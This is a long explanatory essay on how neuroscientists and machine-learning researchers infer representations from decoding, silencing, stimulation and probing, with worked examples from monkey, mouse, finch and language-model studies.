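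Animacy was decodable all along the ventral stream, the pathway through the lower part of the brain that is important for recognising objects. The proportion of voxels that also predicted reaction times rose from the early areas of this pathway to the later ones. In the second experiment, which covered the whole brain, animacy was also decodable from prefrontal cortex, but the researchers found no evidence that it was in a format suitable for the decision there.

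The two columns differ, but the second may leave out voxels whose information the brain uses, either because the model of the decision is wrong or because the brain uses the information for another task. The model has trouble with inanimate objects, since there was no measurable relation between distance and speed when people sorted them. One suggestion is that people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they don't find any.

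A voxel can also appear in the second column without contributing to the decision. Grootswagers and colleagues point out that a middle area such as V4 might predict reaction times only because later areas inherit the structure of its patterns. Or some property of the pictures might make objects easier both to recognise and to decode. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, note that earlier experiments of this kind had not controlled for shape, which often differs between animals and other objects. The proposed improvement narrows the candidates, but its evidence is still correlational, as Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge.

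### A map of the whole mouse brain

A survey of the mouse brain shows how much the dictum would commit us to. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice, made by 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The main analyses cover 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 brain regions.

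The team could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions, or 81%. They could use nearly all of the regions to decode whether the mouse had just received a reward. They could decode the mouse's choice from many regions shortly before the wheel moved, and the side of the stimulus from fewer.

The speed of a wheel could be decoded from four-fifths of these regions, but this is not strong evidence that they represent it, because there are other explanations. Movement changes what a mouse feels and sees, and it goes along with arousal, which affects activity in much of the brain. The reward signals may largely reflect licking, since many regions showed a rhythm of about 10 cycles a second that closely matched the licking when the water arrived.

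The decoder could partly predict wheel speed without information about the particular movement. As a check, the team tried to use the brain recordings from one session to decode wheel movements from other sessions, including those of other mice. This partly worked, apparently because speed follows a similar course from one turn to the next. They therefore counted a region only if its activity predicted movements from the same session significantly better than movements from other sessions.

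The task variables also correlate with one another. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so activity that reflected only the choice would allow a decoder to identify the stimulus side correctly about 81% of the time. The patch appeared on the same side in 80% of the trials within a block, so activity that reflected only the mouse's expectations would allow nearly the same accuracy. The team's decoding analysis doesn't separate these possibilities. In another analysis, the team compared trials that differed in only one variable and found that 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the stimulus and 4% to the upcoming choice.

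That analysis may miss weak signals spread over many neurons, and some visual neurons probably responded to parts of the screen where the patch never appeared, so more neurons may matter than the low percentages suggest. Still, the comparison shows that a region's place on a decoding map depends partly on which other variables the researcher holds fixed.

### Is there a neural code?

The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks this dependence undermines the whole idea of a neural code. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), Brette argued that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes some property, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity carries no information about.

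Suppose, for example, that an experimenter records from the imaginary V1 neuron while showing the animal only high-contrast lines that are either vertical or lean 20 degrees to the right. The experimenter can then infer from a rate of 20 spikes a second that the line leans to the right. But the neuron might also fire at that rate in response to a faint vertical line or a line that leans to the left. The experimenter can ignore these possibilities because the experiment excludes them, but the animal can't rule them out from the spike count.

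The brain can partly avoid this problem by reading many neurons at once, since others may respond to contrast or to lines that lean to the left. This helps with the features that those neurons distinguish, but the argument still applies to whatever the experimenter held fixed for the whole group. Brette also objected that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter can compare the spikes with a list of the stimuli, but the brain has only the spikes and its own actions.

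David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied that Brette misdescribes the causal claims neuroscientists make when they talk about coding. Scientists often study a complex system by varying one factor while holding others fixed, and they can combine the results into a larger model. On this view, a tuning curve is a legitimate partial description of what a neuron does, even if it holds only under certain conditions.

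The psychologist C. R. Gallistel defends neural codes for a different reason. A desert ant follows a winding path in search of food and then runs almost straight home. To do so, it must record how far it has gone and in which direction, in a form it can use in later calculations. Gallistel takes this record to be a literal code, with physical symbols that stand for quantities.

Both defences seem right, but neither justifies inferring content from a tuning curve. Barack and Jaegle show that an experiment with fixed conditions can be informative, which is compatible with Brette's claim that its result doesn't establish what the firing means outside those conditions. Gallistel's argument makes it likely that ants have some code for distance, but it doesn't show that the code consists of firing rates. Gallistel himself suspects that the brain stores such quantities in molecules inside its cells.

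### Information, usable information and used information

Some of these disputes may arise because researchers mean different things by "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which people use the word:

- **Level 1, information.** A state represents anything that it carries information about.
- **Level 2, usable information.** The information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use, or both.
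- **Level 3, used information.** The state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

A tuning curve is typical evidence at Level 1. Linear decoding belongs to Level 2, because choosing a simple decoder involves an assumption about what the rest of the brain could read. Level 3 requires evidence about causes. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations, and which they used in their publications. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, but nobody did the reverse.

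The data processing inequality limits what later areas can represent at Level 1. But at Level 2, a later area can represent something the retina doesn't, because it puts the same information into a format that a simple decoder can read.

Level 1 does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prisms that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say their visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet their internal states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's, just as flipping every digit on a telegraph line loses no information.

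At Level 2, we make assumptions about goals or formats that allow a representation to be wrong. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that an outlet and a real face produce the same activity in the fusiform face area. At Level 1, this activity represents "face or face-like object" and is correct in both cases. At Level 2, if we assume that the area's task is to help identify other people, the response to the outlet is a misrepresentation.

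An outlet could also count as a face because of the format of the area's activity. The patterns for faces and outlets might differ in a way that a complex decoder could detect but a simple one could not. If the rest of the brain can use only the differences that a simple decoder could detect, some outlets will count as faces.

The first of these is the disjunction problem again. Assuming a task for the brain area solves it at Level 2, but Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at this level determines which task is right. A researcher who assumed the area's task was to detect anything with two dark spots above a third would not count its response to such a pattern as an error.

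At Level 3, a misrepresentation is a state that causes a particular mistake by affecting behaviour as though something were so when it isn't. Someone who grasps at empty air presumably has an internal state whose effects would be appropriate if an object were there. This level also allows for misuse, which is how Baker and colleagues describe the prism case. The information about the object's location is present and usable, but the brain uses it wrongly to guide the hand.

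Level 3 connects error with actual failures but still relies on a view of what the system is trying to do. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the frog. Researchers have known for decades that activity in the frog's tectum helps control its snapping, but this hasn't settled the dispute about what that activity represents.

### Four measures and the frog

Pohl and colleagues, who include Barack, classify the evidence for representation rather than the meanings of the word. Three of their four measures use information theory. They call the feature of interest s, the neural response r and any other features n:

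- Sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), is 1 if the other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

They also define a conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), which measures sensitivity to the feature while the other features are held fixed. They define the remaining dimension, functionality, in causal terms, as whether the brain uses the response.

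They use apples to explain why conditional measures are needed. If red apples are ripe, green ones aren't, and a brain area responds only to colour, its activity will also be sensitive to ripeness. If the experimenter adds a variety that stays green when ripe, the sensitivity to ripeness disappears when colour is held fixed. This partly answers Brette, because the experimenter varies and measures some of the conditions that would otherwise be taken for granted.

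Applied to the original frog cell, which responds equally to flies and pellets, the measures give these results:

| Feature of interest | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity with the other feature fixed | Invariance to the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Small dark thing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1 |

"Small dark thing" clearly scores better than "fly" on these measures. Once we know that something small and dark is present, we learn nothing from the firing about whether it is a fly. In a pond without pellets, the two features would always occur together, so the measures couldn't separate them, just as an experimenter with only the first kind of apple couldn't separate ripeness from colour.

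Pohl and colleagues warn that the results depend on which features the analysis includes. If we add the image on the frog's retina, and the cell responds to objects only through that image, then the cell's sensitivity to the small dark thing also falls to 0 once the image is fixed, so the distality problem remains.

Pohl and colleagues allow for error by letting sensitivity be less than 1. Someone who is bad at identifying trees may have a state that often wrongly represents a tree as a beech, though the state may still be more sensitive to tree species than to any other feature. This is close to Eliasmith's theory, but it brings back the disjunction problem for the frog's cell.

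Sensitivity corresponds roughly to Baker and colleagues' Level 1, and functionality to Level 3. Usable format has no exact counterpart among the three formulas, because mutual information stays the same however the brain encodes a feature, as long as some decoder could recover it. Invariance is the closest match, and Baker and colleagues count it as one way for information to be usable.

Functionality is the dimension that recordings alone can't establish. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that plays no part in judging whether an apple is ripe but receives activity spilling over from the area that represents ripeness. If the spillover were a faithful copy of the original activity, both would score the same on all three formulas, and a decoder would do equally well with either.

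## Tests of whether a brain uses the information it carries

Neuroscientists look at an animal's behaviour to find out whether a brain area uses a signal or only receives a copy of it. One common measure, choice probability, is based on trials where the stimulus was identical but the animal gave different answers. It measures how often a neuron fired more on a trial where the animal chose the answer matching the stimulus the neuron responds to most than on a trial where it chose the other answer. A value of 0.5 means the firing doesn't predict the choice, and a value of 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

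Because the stimulus is the same, it can't explain why the neuron's firing predicts the choice. But the firing may not have influenced the choice. The forming decision may feed back to the neuron, or something else, such as an expected reward, may affect both the firing and the choice. Goris (2017) found that choice-related activity in sensory neurons varied widely between observers and could reflect processes separate from the decision.

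Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, showed directly that a signal can predict a choice without contributing to it. They recorded from area MT in monkeys judging motion and from V4 in monkeys judging shapes, then stopped nearby neurons from firing with the drug muscimol. The electrodes still picked up local field potentials, slower electrical signals that partly reflect input from elsewhere. The silenced neurons could not pass anything on, yet signals at 30 to 70 cycles a second predicted the monkeys' choices about as well as before, with a choice probability of 0.521 compared with 0.526, both slightly but reliably above 0.5. In V4, a decoder could also still identify the shape about 62% of the time from higher-frequency signals, which is a reason to be cautious about the decoder's dictum.

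Those higher-frequency signals, at 70 to 150 cycles a second, no longer predicted the choice once the neurons stopped firing. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal role. This result is weaker evidence than the one at lower frequencies, because a signal that depends on local firing would disappear whether that firing caused the choice or only reflected it.

### Stimulating and silencing

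The classic positive result comes from area MT. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that damage to MT impairs judgements of motion, that its neurons are sensitive enough to account for an animal's performance, and that stimulating these neurons changes the animal's judgements.

*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) reported the third result. A monkey watched a display of moving dots and reported their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. When the experimenters passed a small current through an electrode in MT, the monkey more often chose the direction that the neurons near the tip preferred. Damage can impair a judgement for many reasons, but a shift towards a particular direction is hard to explain unless the rest of the brain uses those neurons' firing as evidence for that direction.

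The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed to be the next stage. While a monkey watches the dots, many LIP neurons gradually increase or decrease their firing, and they do so faster when the motion is stronger. We would expect this of neurons that add up evidence until the monkey decides. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced each in turn with muscimol. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP seemed much more closely involved in the decision.

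Silencing showed the opposite pattern. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the experimenters moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug hadn't simply made the monkeys drowsy. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by a statistically insignificant 3.7%, and the monkeys showed no new bias towards either target.

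Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the drug had stopped LIP neurons from firing. The drug also affected behavior in a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two targets and chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's activity may reflect feedback from a decision made elsewhere, though they allowed that other areas might perform the same function in parallel.

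Earlier evidence had suggested that LIP does contribute to decisions. Hanks (2006) reported that stimulating LIP influenced both the monkeys' decisions and how long they took. Katz's group replied that the stimulating current can also activate areas connected to LIP.

A stronger challenge came from Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, after mapping where the relevant LIP neurons were, and analysed the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session.

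Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that "causation does not imply necessity", since other areas had apparently compensated for the loss. MT can show a similar effect. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues found that suppressing MT neurons with light biased monkeys' judgements only temporarily (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, 2018).

The disagreement about LIP isn't fully settled. Katz's group looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen's group suggests that the earlier injections missed many relevant neurons, and that the earlier display may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time. The display can't be the whole explanation, because Katz's group also found no effect with the standard moving dots.

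Even the positive result doesn't show that LIP adds up evidence. The reliable effect was a bias against one side, much like the effect of making that side less likely to be rewarded. Jeurissen's group points out that the other hemisphere's LIP, which carries evidence for both answers, was still working, so we should expect a bias whether or not LIP adds up evidence.

### Information that is both present and read out

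Silencing an area removes all of its neurons' activity, so it doesn't show which feature of that activity the animal was using, such as how many times a neuron fired or exactly when. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017), Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues proposed measuring intersection information, which is the part of the information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

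Separate measurements of the information that neurons carry about a stimulus and about an animal's choice can't show whether the animal uses the stimulus information to choose. Suppose that two neurons both fire early when an animal sees green and late when it sees blue, so that the sum of their firing times indicates the colour. A later area that receives no signal of when the stimulus appeared can use only the difference between the two times, which is unrelated to the colour. If the animal's choice depends on that difference, the pair of neurons carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but the animal can't use the pair to tell green from blue.

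Panzeri and colleagues therefore compare the neuron's response with the animal's choice on each trial. If the animal relies on the neuron, it should tend to be wrong when the neuron's response indicates the wrong stimulus. Suppose a monkey judges whether dots are moving left or right and is correct on 75 of 100 trials, while a decoder that reads one of the monkey's neurons is correct on 80. Each is as accurate for leftward motion as for rightward motion.

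| Trials on which | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder and monkey are both right | 60 | 72 |
| Only the decoder is right | 20 | 8 |
| Only the monkey is right | 15 | 3 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 17 |

The simplest version of the measure is the proportion of trials in the first row. It is 0.60 when the errors are unrelated, which is the value expected by chance (0.8 × 0.75), and 0.72 when they are shared. With shared errors, the monkey is right on 90% of the trials where the decoder is right and on only 15% of those where the decoder is wrong. Even with unrelated errors, the decoder's answer matches the monkey's on 65 trials, because both usually match the motion.

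Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, developed a version in bits that doesn't depend on a particular decoder. For a stimulus S, a response R and a choice C, it is the smaller of two quantities:

min [ SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C) ]

SI is the information that the two variables after the colon share about the variable before it. The first quantity is not enough on its own, because two independent variables can share information about a third, so a response that carried no information about the stimulus could get a positive score. The result cannot exceed the response's information about the stimulus or about the choice.

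If we treat the decoder's answer as the response, this formula gives 0.19 bits for the shared errors in the example and 0.07 bits for the unrelated ones. The second score is above 0 because the stimulus alone makes the cell and the choice agree to some extent. So a positive score isn't enough to show that the brain uses the information. The experimenter has to compare it with the score after shuffling the responses among trials with the same stimulus, which removes any link between response and choice that isn't due to the stimulus.

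Pica and colleagues analysed 299 neurons in the touch area of rats' cortex, recorded while the rats told textures apart with their whiskers. The exact timing of the spikes and their overall rate carried about the same amount of information about texture, roughly 0.009 bits each. But about 80% of the information in the timing was intersection information, compared with about 30% of the information in the rate.

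The rats were right 76.9% of the time. With two equally common and equally difficult textures, a weak signal whose errors were unrelated to the rats' errors would score about (2 × 0.769 − 1)², or 29%, of its information about texture. The figure for spike rate is therefore roughly what we would expect if the rats ignored spike rate, while the figure for timing is far higher.

A high score can still mislead, because a copy of the signal would score just as high. Pica's group found that in mice judging the location of a sound, the proportion of intersection information was higher in posterior parietal cortex (73%) than in auditory cortex (24%). Yet Katz's group cites a study of rats in which posterior parietal activity tracked accumulating evidence, but silencing the area left the decisions intact. The results don't conflict, because the species and tasks differ, but they show why both groups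 that developed the measure want to combine it with intervention. If the experimenter sets the neurons' activity directly, any effect on the choice must come from that activity and not from whatever normally accompanies it.

### What an effect on behaviour can hide

Setting or silencing activity in one part of the brain also changes activity in others. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied the area Nif in zebra finches, which sing a single learned song. When they silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but the song was badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. From this result alone, an experimenter might conclude that Nif stores part of the song.

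Birds with permanent damage to Nif, by contrast, sang much as before when they started again two days later, though they hadn't practised in the meantime. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, an area essential for song. After the experimenters damaged Nif on one side, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. HVC's activity during song returned to its earlier pattern over the next few days. So the sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, but once HVC had adjusted, it could produce the song without Nif.

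Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats with permanent damage there could still perform the skill when tested days later. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the finches to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. We can know that Nif makes a difference to the song without knowing what it contributes.

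More recent work supports this reading of Nif. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) damaged Nif and three other areas in the same birds, and song quality fell only temporarily. They also silenced Uva, a part of the thalamus that sends input to HVC, during a song phrase. The birds could still finish the phrase but were less likely to start another. Uva's input thus seems to allow the song to begin without specifying what comes next.

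Stimulation can mislead in a similar way. In earlier experiments, applying a current to Uva interrupted the song, which suggested that Uva controls when HVC moves from one syllable to the next. When Trusel and colleagues used light to activate only the Uva neurons that project to HVC, the birds kept singing. Activating the surrounding thalamus as well did interrupt the song, apparently because the birds reacted as if they had seen something.

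The finches also suggest another explanation of the LIP result. Silencing LIP may have briefly disrupted areas that receive its input, which then adjusted, as HVC did. But Jeurissen's monkeys, unlike the finches, were practising the task as they recovered, and two of them still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. This fits task-specific compensation better than a general recovery of the downstream areas, but it doesn't rule out such a recovery.

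The opposite mistake is to conclude that an area plays no part because silencing it has no effect. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember which movement to make during a short delay. Activity in the motor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either hemisphere can therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one could easily have concluded that the plan was held elsewhere.

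### What a used signal is about

The experiments on MT meet the requirement of Baker and colleagues' third level, since activity there affects what the monkey does, but they don't settle what the activity represents. The monkey keeps its eyes still while it watches the dots, so motion on the screen always comes with motion of the image across the retina, and the activity could represent either. Stimulation doesn't decide between them, because a current in MT can make the monkey report motion that is neither on the screen nor on the retina, and the firing is then false whichever it represents. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) point out in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth* that MT neurons can also be selective for depth, so "motion" may leave out part of what they signal.

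For LIP, a third candidate is a planned eye movement. Experimenters usually place one of the two targets where the recorded neurons respond, so "the dots are moving right" and "look at the right-hand target" predict the same firing. The choice between these readings affects what counts as an error. If stimulation makes the monkey look right when the dots are moving left, the firing is false if it reports the motion, but not if it is a plan to look right, because the monkey carries out that plan.

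There is evidence for both readings. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) links LIP's role in free choices mainly to eye movements. But *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) cites recordings in which LIP neurons accumulated evidence even when experimenters separated the decision from the movement used to report it.

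In a newer task, described in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), two monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had decided, then looked at another target to report the direction. Separating the two reports helps to distinguish a signal to stop watching from a signal about the answer, but it doesn't show whether the neural activity represents motion on the screen or motion on the retina.

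An experimenter could separate those two by having the monkey follow a moving point with its eyes, so that a still scene moves across the retina. If MT's activity and the monkey's answers both matched the motion on the screen, the retinal reading would look much less plausible. If the activity matched the motion on the retina and later areas corrected for the eye movement, the theories would give different results. Neander's could assign motion on the retina as the content if selection favoured responding to it, while on Millikan's the content would depend on what the later areas needed to guide behaviour successfully.

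## Probing artificial networks for information

Artificial networks are much easier to record from than brains. A researcher can measure the activity of every unit without noise, and the same input produces the same activity every time. Many researchers have used this access the way neuroscientists use decoders. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity, and take success as evidence that the network represents the property. But probes succeed very easily, which weakens this inference.

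### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates a token's list using the lists of other tokens. The numbers in a token's list at a given layer are called its activations.

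Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations carry information about parts of speech. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activations for each word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Training the probe adjusts its weights and constant to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

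A probe trained on a layer with two units might learn weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. Its total for a word is 1.5 times the first activation, minus the second, minus 0.5. The probe estimates the probability that the word is a noun as 1/(1 + e^−total).

| Word | Activations | Total | Probability of noun | Correct label | Surprisal of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love" in "love is blind" | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Noun | 0.29 bits |
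| "love" in "they love cheese" | 0.5, 1.5 | −1.25 | 0.22 | Verb | 0.36 bits |
| "run" in "a long run" | 1, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Noun | 0.86 bits |
| "run" in "they run" | 1, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | Verb | 1.69 bits |

The probe gets three of the four words right, so its accuracy is 75%. Its average surprisal is 0.80 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows only that nouns and verbs are equally common. If the same average held for a large set of new words, the activations would carry at least 0.20 bits about the part of speech. They might carry more, because a better probe could have a lower average surprisal.

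Real probes can have tens of thousands of weights. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has 1,024 activations per word in each layer, so a linear probe that chooses among the 45 part-of-speech tags in a standard English tag set has more than 46,000 weights.

### Information that is too easy to find

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a probe of this kind on ELMo's first layer, and it tagged 97.2% of words with the correct part of speech. But a probe on an untrained network, which combined ELMo's word vectors using random weights, reached 96.3%. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can usually tag it correctly.

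Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that the problem is more general. They treated probing as a way of estimating the mutual information between a network's activations and a property such as part of speech. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They don't carry less either, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, because one could then in principle work out the sentence from the activations. The two amounts are therefore equal:

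I(property; activations) = I(property; sentence)

The same is true of an untrained network and of a cipher that scrambles the sentence reversibly, so mutual information can't show what a network has contributed.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much more information activations carry than a simpler description of the same word, a fixed vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. They called the difference the gain, and estimated it for the language model BERT in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fixed vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activations to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

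In six of the languages, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain can't be negative, so these estimates are rough. Gains were larger for grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object of a verb, but never exceeded about 12%. Even a perfectly measured gain would be a property of the language and not of BERT, since it would be the amount of information the rest of a sentence adds about a word's grammar once we know the word.

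Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most powerful probe they can train, because it gives the closest estimate. This went against the usual advice to keep probes simple. They accepted that a network might make information easier to extract, but thought nobody had yet properly defined ease of extraction.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed judging a probe by how well it does on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only do well by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

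| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it lets the probe memorise nearly all the random ones. The probe's success with the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about how ELMo organises grammatical information.

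Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than one on the first layer and barely more than one on the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something like part of speech.

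Pimentel and colleagues objected that choosing probes for their selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a large hidden layer often mistagged "Systems" as a plural name, and the linear probe made this error less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the more powerful probe was combining signs of a plural and of a name in a way that ELMo does not, whereas Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the same errors that researchers need a better probe still. I think the groups were asking different questions. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is there, but it reveals less about the form the information takes.

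Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how early a state occurred. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On two open-weight models, all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

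### The length of a description

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a long text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule predicts the tags from the activations, she can save bits by using a probe that captures the rule. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to describe the probe and to correct its predictions.

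One way to count both costs is to send the tags in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without using the activations.
2. She and Bob each train the same probe on those tags.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and the cost of each tag is its surprisal.
4. They retrain the probe on all the tags sent so far, and repeat the process until Bob has them all.

Bob can train the probe himself, so Alice never has to send it. If the rule is simple, the probe predicts well after a few examples, and the later blocks take few bits to send. If the probe has to memorise each word separately, the early blocks still take many bits.

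Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two large hidden layers. Without the activations, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to encode.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
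| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with the random tags than with the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. These code lengths were also much less sensitive than accuracy to the size of the probe. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, with a larger set of tagged text, probes on ELMo's first layer were 97.8% accurate, compared with 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The description length of the tags was 192 kilobits with the trained layer, 294 with the random one and 462 with the word vectors alone. The random layer therefore achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving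 over the word vectors, presumably because even random weights mix each word with its neighbours. Without the untrained network for comparison, a researcher would attribute the whole saving to training.

Description length still depends on what kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to use, so it measures how easily that kind of probe can learn the tags, which is not a property of the activations alone. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should consider accuracy and complexity together, because a method that scores probes on only one is easy to game.

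### Information that is present but not needed

All of these methods measure what a probe can extract. Two studies from 2020 asked whether the network itself needs the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They then probed the trained network for tense, using new sentences in both the past and the present. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

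Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, still above chance. Again, whether tense could have helped with the task made little difference.

Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, where a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information irrelevant to its task.

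In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's activations to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict a property, then erased the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT predicted the words of the text, compared with about 94% before the erasure. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

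| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
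| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

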